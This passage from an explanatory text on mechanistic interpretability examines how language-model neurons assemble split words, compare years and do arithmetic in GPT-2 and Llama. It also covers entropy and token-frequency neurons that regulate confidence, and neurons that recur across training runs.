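A neuron could be active only on "social security" and have output weights that are all zero. A probe that read its activation would detect the phrase perfectly, but removing the neuron would change nothing because it adds nothing to the residual stream. A phrase can also be decodable from a neuron but unused by the model if the neuron writes in directions that no later component reads.

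*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two other reasons for caution. A probe may detect something that merely tends to occur with the property, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Limiting the probe to a few neurons reduces the risk from noise. Using near misses such as "national security" rules out some correlated properties, but neither precaution tests whether the model uses the information.

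Language models can carry information that they fail to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* examines trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still identified the correct answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

The opposite also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from the objects' middle-layer vectors, yet patching those vectors changed the model's answer. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the objects' vectors, but patching them had no effect.

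*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by splitting activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed the output much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. A large weight in a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

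Gurnee and colleagues ablated some neurons, but not the groups for compound words. Setting one neuron for French text to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in Pythia-70M, while removing a comparable neuron from Pythia-6.9B raised it by 0.2%. Removing single neurons associated with facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect. For "social security", their results show that the phrase can be detected from the sum of three neurons, but not that any later layer uses this information.

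### Causal tests of word assembly

Models also have to combine tokens when the tokenizer has split a word. Kamoda and colleagues found signs of this detokenization in GPT-2's first-layer attention, and Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the next step with activation patching. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then compared residual streams near the end of the network, matching the one at the last piece against the one for the intact word. The cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the model has reassembled the word, was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

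Because "error" and "poor" share their last piece, only attention can make their representations differ at that position. Busigin and Pinter replaced the layer 1 attention output for words like "error" with the output for words like "poor", and measured how far the result moved towards the representation of "poor". On average, this closed 53% of the gap. A similar replacement closed only 6% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the large effect is specific to assembling words from pieces.

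They then used pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", each split after "fo". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53%. This is good causal evidence for the division of labour in the "social security" example, where attention carries the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one.

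Setting the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece to zero lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP lowered it by about as much, and removing any MLP after layer 3 had little effect. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the layer 1 output up from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly. They take this as evidence against a discrete lookup, in which the MLP either retrieves the word or does not. But they scaled the output after the neurons had already responded to their inputs, so the smooth rise doesn't show whether individual neurons apply a threshold to the two pieces.

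Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Models with RoPE did most of the processing within one to five layers, while models with learned position embeddings took five to ten. They suggest that heads with learned positions need several layers to locate the previous token precisely. They did not test this, but it is consistent with GPT-2 small, where L4H11 depends on less precise heads in earlier layers.

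The method needs a whole-word representation for comparison, so it does not work for "social security", which is always at least two tokens. It also patches the output of an entire MLP, so it does not show which neurons combine the tokens or whether they overlap as they seem to in Pythia.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how to test a chosen group of neurons. They keep the group active and replace the activations of all other neurons with their averages, then do the reverse. If m is a measure of the model's behaviour, the two results are

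faithfulness = (m(only the group active) − m(none active)) / (m(full model) − m(none active))

completeness = (m(all but the group active) − m(none active)) / (m(full model) − m(none active))

A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If a second group can do the same job, the first may still have high faithfulness, but its completeness will be far from 0 because the model works without it. Together, the two measures therefore detect the redundancy that makes ordinary ablations hard to interpret.

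Arora and colleagues applied this test to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After a prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference rather than by how well a probe could read them. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons for the individual steps and changed the answer by altering their activations.

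The same test could show whether a model uses the three "social security" neurons, if the test removes them together. In the worked example, the later neuron has a bias of −1.5 and normally receives three units of input. If one neuron is removed, the later neuron still receives two units and stays active. It switches off only when a second is removed as well. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore make each of them seem unnecessary.

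## Neurons that compare years and do arithmetic

The "social security" neurons all respond to the same phrase, but neurons can also divide a calculation, each contributing a different part of the answer. To complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for example, GPT-2 small has to favour endings above 32, and no single neuron can produce that cutoff.

### From the start year to the last position

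Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built 10,000 sentences of this form, with 120 different nouns and start years whose last two digits ran from 02 to 98. They chose years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so the model only has to predict the last two digits. Their main measure was

probability difference = (total probability of endings after the start year) − (total probability of all other endings)

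It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.

To find the responsible components, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route. They took the replacement output from the same sentence with the start year's last two digits changed from 32 to 01. A component that normally makes endings above 32 more likely then does the same for all endings above 01, including the wrong ones from 02 to 32. Other replacement years would have given a weaker signal because they would have made fewer wrong endings more likely.

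The last four MLPs (8 to 11) and the head L9H1 had the largest direct effects. An MLP cannot read earlier positions, so Hanna and colleagues searched for heads that supply the start year. They found seven in layers 5 to 9, including L9H1. These heads attend from the last position to the start year's final two digits and copy them. After "1732", they raise the logit of "32" the most. That would be a wrong answer, so the MLPs have to turn the copy into a preference for larger numbers.

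The table shows how much performance fell when Hanna and colleagues patched an MLP's direct route to the logits or its route through later MLPs.

| MLP | Direct route | Through later MLPs | Endings it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | mainly the start year itself |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | those after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | those after the start year |
| 11 | – | none possible | roughly the first 50 after the start year |

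To test the whole circuit, they gave the real start year only to these heads and MLPs, along the connections they had identified, and gave 01 to everything else. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −0.366.

### How neurons add up to a cutoff

Each neuron in MLP 10 has a fixed output vector, so its direct contribution to the logit of ending y after start year s is

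a_n(s) × o_n(y)

where a_n(s) is the neuron's activation and o_n(y) is the entry for y in W_U w_out. The start year can change the size of this contribution, and sometimes its sign, but not its shape. A neuron that favours endings above 32 after "1732" cannot favour only endings above 40 after "1740". To move the cutoff, the model has to combine several neurons in different proportions.

In the following example, neurons A and B are active for both start years, C only for 32 and D only for 40. The numbers are changes in logits.

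| Neuron | 00–19 | 20–32 | 33–40 | 41–60 | 61–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum for start year 32 (A + B + C) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum for start year 40 (A + B + D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A and B together raise a broad range of years about equally, and C or D cancels this increase for the years that are too early. Without C, the model would raise 25 as much as 35 after "1732", but its predictions after "1740" would not change.

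Hanna and colleagues patched all 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 one at a time and found that most had almost no effect. Among the ten most important, one always raises later years, whatever the start year. Another contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the rest. The summed contributions of the top ten form an imperfect version of "greater than", and those of the top 100 or 200 show a consistent jump just after the start year.

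The formula requires more neurons because each of the 97 possible start years needs a step in a different place. None of these steps is a weighted sum of the others, so one layer would need about 97 neurons to produce them all exactly. Ten neurons can only approximate them, although MLPs 9 and 11 also help.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which replaces MLPs with transcoders, supports the account of the inputs. First-layer features for two-digit numbers passed information through attention head L9H1 to the MLP 10 features that varied most across these prompts.

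It is less clear how the model represents the start year. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors entering the MLPs in two dimensions, the start years appeared in numerical order, but the comparison does not seem to depend on this order. Removing those two dimensions hardly affected the predictions, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 0.647.

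### Where the comparison works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then tested the original circuit on other prompts by replacing every connection outside it. On "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the circuit recovered 98.8% of performance. On a prompt about a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17", it recovered 88.9%. On a list of increasing years, it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

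The same circuit also operates on prompts where it leads to wrong answers. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small predicts numbers above 32, although the war must have started earlier. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. The circuit would help with "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model uses other components there and repeats "32".

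These errors suggest that the circuit responds to the general form of a prompt, regardless of which comparison the prompt requires. The neurons could be a lookup table of the endings that follow each start year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found an additional stage when a model compares two numbers in its prompt. Some neurons compare the numbers only within particular ranges, and later neurons combine these local results to indicate almost perfectly which number is larger, whatever the range. Their outputs form a single direction in the residual stream, and changing it changes the model's answer. One yes-or-no direction would not be enough for GPT-2's year task, because there the neurons' sum has to favour a whole range of possible endings.

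*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. All of them had neurons that respond to a limited range of numbers and neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily as the number increases. A search based on linear correlation finds only the second kind, because a neuron that peaks in the middle of the range has little overall slope. The study did not test whether the models use these neurons to calculate.

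### Arithmetic by many simple rules

Arithmetic problems usually have one right answer, so the neurons have to single out one number. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do this by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300.

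In Llama 3 8B, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. L16H21 attends to the first number, L2H2 to the operator and L15H13 to the second number. MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer. For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in these layers by activation patching and kept the top 200 in each of the 16 layers, or 3,200 in total. Replacing the activations of the other neurons in these layers with their averages preserved most of the model's behaviour.

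To describe what a neuron does, they recorded its activation for every pair of numbers and compared the pattern with a list of possible rules:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2
- certain digits have certain values, such as a 5 in the tens place
- the two numbers are identical
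- the result is one of a few specific values (for division only)

To test a neuron against a rule that k prompts satisfied, the researchers took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and calculated the share that satisfied the rule. For rules about the result, they ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by how much its output promotes the correct answer. A neuron matched a rule if the share was at least 60%, and it could match several rules. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one. The standard is lenient for broad rules. For example, half of all prompts have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would already score about 50% on that rule.

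The rules can together produce an exact answer even if each one is vague. Suppose four neurons respond to "226 − 68 =", and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its rule.

| Rule for the result | 158 | 157 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

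The correct answer, 158, wins by 1. Without the tens-digit neuron it would tie with 168.

### Removing the rules that apply to a prompt

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on prompts that did not fit it. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other rules that support the same answer.

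In the second test, they listed the rules that applied to a given prompt, removed the neurons that best matched those rules, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the model does not seem to have used a different method earlier in training.

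This is strong evidence that the classification identifies which neurons matter for which problems, but it does not show what share of correct answers the rules alone could produce. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit for Llama 3 8B accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the circuit includes whole MLPs, and the measure is based on the ratio of the correct answer's logit to the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, even though the model answers incorrectly.

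The rules also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 8 must already have combined the last digits of both numbers. The rule describes when the neuron is active but not how it combines those digits.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an explanation for that step. They propose that models represent a number a by its size and its position on several circles:

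a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, a full turn takes ten steps, so a number's position gives its last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line and one circle together form a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the T = 10 circle, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the T = 100 circle, the angles are 25.2° and 28.8°, and their total of 54° is the position of 15. Together, the two positions identify the sum as 15.

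The helix representation was tested by patching GPT-J's residual stream at the first number. Patching in the actual vector from another prompt raised the logit of that prompt's answer by up to 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine-term helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. The helix therefore retains most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses for addition.

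Heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the last position. There, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. With only 4,587 neurons active, about 1% of the total, GPT-J answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of about 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with fitted cosine formulas, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

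Circles may be useful because they tolerate noise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to add numbers along the best straight line through GPT-J's representations, accuracy was below 20% for answers under 100, while the model itself scored more than 80%. GPT-J's errors also fit this explanation, since more than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, which doesn't change the position on the T = 2, 5 and 10 circles.

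The rotation itself is still missing from the evidence. It would require products of the two numbers' coordinates, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

where x and y are the angles of the two numbers on one circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this computation in GPT-J. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of the sum was also a poorer description of the last position, and they suspect that this model uses additional methods.

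### Whether the two accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on arithmetic as divided between algorithms and heuristics, with these two papers on opposite sides. But a single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose that a neuron's activation on a + b is

cos(2π(a + b − 8)/10)

This neuron reads the T = 10 circle. It is most active on exactly the tenth of prompts whose answers end in 8, so it would score 100% on Nikankin and colleagues' test for that rule. Similarly, a neuron that reads a circle with a long period can appear to implement a range rule.

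Answers ending in 7 or 9 would help to tell the accounts apart, because a neuron that implements a strict rule should be inactive on them, while the cosine neuron would still reach 81% of its maximum. Rotating the representation of the sum could also distinguish the accounts. If the model uses the T = 10 circle, a 36° rotation should shift the model towards an answer whose last digit is one higher, whatever the two numbers are. There would be no reason to expect such a regular change from unrelated rules.

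Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, carried out interventions of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. When they patched the relevant part of the residual stream from month questions into prompts such as "a+b=", the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

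Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to find the circles on addition prompts, then used the probes to set a new sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved towards the new sum, which is good evidence that all these tasks use the same circles. However, they had to make the edit ten times as strong as the model's own signal, so later layers may also rely on other information.

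Much of the addition was traced to 28 neurons in layer 18, chosen because their output weights align with the directions that carry the sum. The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron in the period-5 cluster, for example, adds an arrow on that circle whose length depends on the two numbers. The cluster's arrows add up to one that points to the answer's remainder after division by 5.

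Two of the 28 neurons handle whether a sum is odd or even. Removing them shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Each neuron follows something like a rule, while the clusters as a whole produce the positions on the circles. At least in this layer, the accounts describe the same neurons at different levels.

Llama's neurons are gated, so each can multiply two readings of the residual stream. In problems about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading, as the trigonometric formula would require. In plain addition, all 28 mix both numbers in both readings. The evidence supports multiplication in general but does not establish that the model uses this exact formula. The helix account also does not obviously explain rules such as "the two numbers are identical", so larger models may combine circles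 with other shortcuts.

### How many neurons make a small group

The counts in these studies differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Model | Neurons | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 in one layer | keep addition accuracy at 86%, down from 95%, without the layer's other neurons |
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 100–200 in one layer | produce a clear cutoff between years |
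| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 3,200 across 16 layers | preserve most arithmetic behaviour for one operator |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 across the model | answer 80% of addition prompts |

The 28 neurons did not add numbers by themselves, because Feucht and colleagues left every other layer intact. They are still important, since removing them lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%. The larger sets also include neurons that turn the sum into an output token.

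*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help to produce a particular digit of the answer. The groups it found contained an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer. The model may not need every neuron that carries information about a digit. The ablations by Feucht and colleagues show that the number needed can be much smaller, since the model performed well with only 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18.

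Several thousand neurons across many layers make up a whole circuit, even if they are only 1% of the model. The clusters in layer 18 are closer to meso-circuits because each has a few neurons and one identifiable task. Arora and colleagues found similar neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, including one in layer 21 that tracks the last digit of a sum and another that tracks whether the sum is even.

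Which neurons belong to such a group still depends on how researchers select them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by a quick gradient-based estimate of their effect on the prediction. Its top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 they had linked to ordinary addition.

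## Neurons that adjust the model's confidence

Neurons can also be grouped by how they change the output, regardless of what activates them. In the last MLP of many language models, a few neurons make the model more or less confident without favouring any particular word. Entropy neurons shrink or enlarge all the logits together. Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of both in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They looked for entropy neurons in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, and for token-frequency neurons in three of the smaller ones.

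### Large weights with little direct effect

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful to the model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to a replica of GPT-2 Medium. They found that neuron 945 in the last layer had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its direct contribution to the logits, W_U w_out, varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so this neuron seemed to have almost no effect. Because it is in the last layer, no later head or neuron could use its output either.

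The one remaining step is the final normalisation, whose division by a factor S also causes part of self-repair. Split the stream into a part r that the unembedding reads and a part n in directions that it almost ignores. If the two parts are perpendicular, then

logits = W_U (r + n) / S ≈ W_U r / S, with S proportional to √(|r|² + |n|²)

A neuron that lengthens n adds nothing to the logits directly, but it increases S and so shrinks them all. If n starts at zero and the neuron makes it √3 times as long as r, S doubles and every logit halves. The table shows the effect on a prediction with three candidates. The last column gives the change in loss, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct token's probability.

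| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability | Change in loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.26 |
| Second | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.74 |
| Third | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 | −1.74 |

Halving the logits keeps the candidates in the same order but raises the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. The loss rises a little when the model's first choice is right and falls by more when it is wrong. The model had originally given its first choice a probability of 87%. If the second candidate is correct whenever the first is not, halving the logits lowers the average loss as long as the first is right less than about 74% of the time.

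Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing neuron 945 at increasingly high activations and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. With neuron 945, the normalisation factor and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron in the previous layer whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.89). Raising that neuron's activation lowered both the factor and the entropy.

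An opposing pair makes sense if n starts out nonzero. A neuron that writes along n lengthens the stream, while one that writes against it shortens the stream until n reaches zero. This might also explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they increased an entropy neuron's activation. Their experiment set the neurons to chosen values, so it showed what the neurons can do but not whether the model uses them this way on ordinary text.

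### Holding the normalisation fixed

Stolfo and colleagues first checked that some directions in the residual stream barely affect the logits. They split the unembedding matrix, W_U, into singular directions, each with a value that measures how strongly it affects the logits. In GPT-2 Small, these values drop almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of the stream's 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into this small subspace, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space.

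Next, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the average absolute change in loss. They repeated the ablation while holding S at its original value, which blocks the route through normalisation and leaves only the direct effect on the logits. From the two results they computed

share through normalisation = 1 − (effect with S fixed) / (total effect)

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.010 normally and by 0.002 with S fixed, the share is 80%.

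They chose six entropy neurons from the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer and compared them with 100 random ones. Fixing S made no significant difference to the effects of the random neurons but greatly reduced those of the entropy neurons. Changes in S accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect must come from what the neurons add to the logits directly. The paper does not give a full count of entropy neurons for any model.

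Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, may explain some of the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream. The unembedding's weakest directions were considerably weaker in the version with dropout. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout leads the model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions free for entropy neurons.

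Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the variable factor S with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the models to work with the change. They then replaced the activation of each of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average. In the original model, this raised the loss for each neuron. In the model without normalisation, the loss did not change, even though the neurons still had large weights and an even effect on the logits.

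This is what the account predicts, since lengthening the residual stream can't shrink the logits if the divisor is constant. But fine-tuning with normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons' effect, so removing normalisation may not account for all of the weakening. The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first calibration figure as 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval.) Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains all of the overconfidence, because the heads and MLPs also receive inputs that are no longer normalised.

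### Hedging on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of an entropy neuron, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, at its average. The model then did slightly better where it was already right and much worse where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", presumably to complete "mesotherapy", and the neuron's high activation at this point reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

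Repeated text is a good test of entropy neurons because induction heads make the model very confident about what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and found that the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially during the second copy. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy, the entropy of GPT-2's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore greatly reduces the confidence that repetition would otherwise produce. In natural text with a repeated phrase of six tokens, the same intervention lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

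Another of the six, neuron 2870, is strongly active only at the start of a repetition, when copying is riskiest. For example, a text that has mentioned "Mr. Smith" may mention a different man after the next "Mr.".

Stolfo and colleagues also looked for the source of the signal by forcing induction heads to attend only to the first token, which switches them off. Doing this to L5H1 cut neuron 2378's activation during the repetition from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. The average doesn't indicate which token to copy, so the neuron must respond mainly to a general sign that text is being repeated.

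The signal seems to reach the entropy neurons indirectly. The induction heads' own outputs often push neuron 2378 and most of the other entropy neurons in the wrong direction, while L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contribute strongly. Adding the average repetition signal during the first copy also barely activated the neurons, so some other component must be involved. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later layers combine the induction heads' signal with one from duplicate-token heads.

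### Token-frequency neurons

Without any information about the context, a model can do no better than to assign each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that the more uncertain Pythia 410M's prediction is, as measured by entropy, the closer it is to these frequencies. They used Pythia because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens.

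A neuron can move the prediction along this line by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If p_freq(t) is the frequency of token t, adding c log p_freq(t) to its logit multiplies its probability by p_freq(t)^c, before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A positive c favours common tokens, and a negative c favours rare ones.

The test for this route resembles the one for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron and then restored the logits' original component along the log-frequency direction. The share of the ablation's effect that disappears shows how much the neuron works through that direction. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, this share was about 60% for the strongest neurons. For some other neurons, restoring the component made the ablation's effect larger, so the share was negative. Those neurons' influence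 through token frequency partly cancels their other effects.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M pulls predictions towards the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which works because the model tends to overpredict them. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's logits are twice the logarithms of these numbers. The model's probabilities are then 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Subtracting each token's log frequency from its logit lowers the most common token's probability and makes all three probabilities equal to the frequencies.

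Neuron 417 makes Pythia less sure of its correct predictions on ordinary text but more sure on repeated passages, where its activation rises and capping it increases the entropy. This may be because, when the model already favours a rare token it is about to copy, suppressing common tokens removes that token's competitors. The term "confidence neuron" therefore fits this group less precisely than it fits the entropy neurons, whose effect depends less on which tokens are involved.

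Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace the frequency effect to the unembedding itself. They found a single direction d in the residual stream for which softmax(W_U d) is close to the token frequencies, using only the unembedding's weights and token counts. It exists in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. If λ is the amount of d in the normalised stream, the prediction becomes

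P(t) ∝ p_freq(t)^λ × L(t)

where L(t) depends on the rest of the stream. Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the words were shuffled, and it jumped back up when one passage suddenly gave way to another. In Llama 3.1 70B it eventually became negative, so the model was marking common tokens down.

On this view, a token-frequency neuron is one of the components that write along d, and a head or an earlier neuron could do the same job. In the formula, a token-frequency neuron changes λ, while an entropy neuron shrinks both λ and the logarithm of L(t) by the same factor. Liu and colleagues changed λ directly and showed that the direction matters. Reducing λ improved the mathematics scores of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whereas increasing it, or making changes of the same size along random directions, lowered them.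 The experiment did not measure how much of λ comes from particular neurons.

### Confidence in newer models

Instruction-tuned chat models tend to be more overconfident than the base models they come from. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that entropy neurons do not explain this difference. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and found that largely the same neurons qualified as entropy neurons before and after tuning. This overlap is stronger evidence against a new set of entropy neurons than against a change in how strongly the existing ones are activated.

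Earlier layers also help adjust the model's confidence. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tested several open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the later layers keep correcting the model's confidence in an answer after the model has selected it.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports a result that fits less well with the idea that entropy neurons only rescale the logits. When the prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training, ablating these neurons switched the model from one source to the other more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Shrinking all the logits equally cannot change which token ranks first, so if the model's preferred answer changed, these neurons must also directly affect particular tokens. That would be consistent with the large direct effects in Pythia and Gemma.

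The null space may also contain signals that no single neuron represents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in this subspace. Some shifted the entropy far more than random directions did, apparently through normalisation. Others had a negligible effect, so a component that writes into the null space does not necessarily control the model's confidence.

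### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron's role is useful to any language model, it should reappear when the model is retrained from a different random start. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated the activations of each neuron in one version with those of every neuron in the other four and kept the best match in each. With tens of thousands of candidates, some would match fairly well by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer.

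They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons did, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. These neurons are typically inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, as one would expect if each detects one specific thing. Many belong to a few families:

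- neurons for a single word or word fragment, mostly in the first two layers, including ones for individual letters of the alphabet
- neurons that respond to the previous token, such as a comma, mostly in layers 4 to 6
- neurons that respond to a position in the text, in layers 0 to 2
- neurons for grammatical features, such as plurals and negation
- neurons for topics, such as medicine or places in Canada

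In the later layers, nearly all the universal neurons clearly affect a set of related tokens. For example, some raise the logits of every year between 1700 and 2050, and others lower them. Neurons that promote tokens become more common from the middle of the network onwards, but near the very end suppressing neurons outnumber them. The suppressing neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many imperfect neurons, some promoting years and others suppressing them, combine into a better-calibrated estimate, which would be another way of regulating confidence.

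Two models could work the same way even if a low percentage of their neurons are universal. With superposition, both could detect "social security" but spread the task over different mixtures of neurons, none of which would have a close match in the other model. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary.

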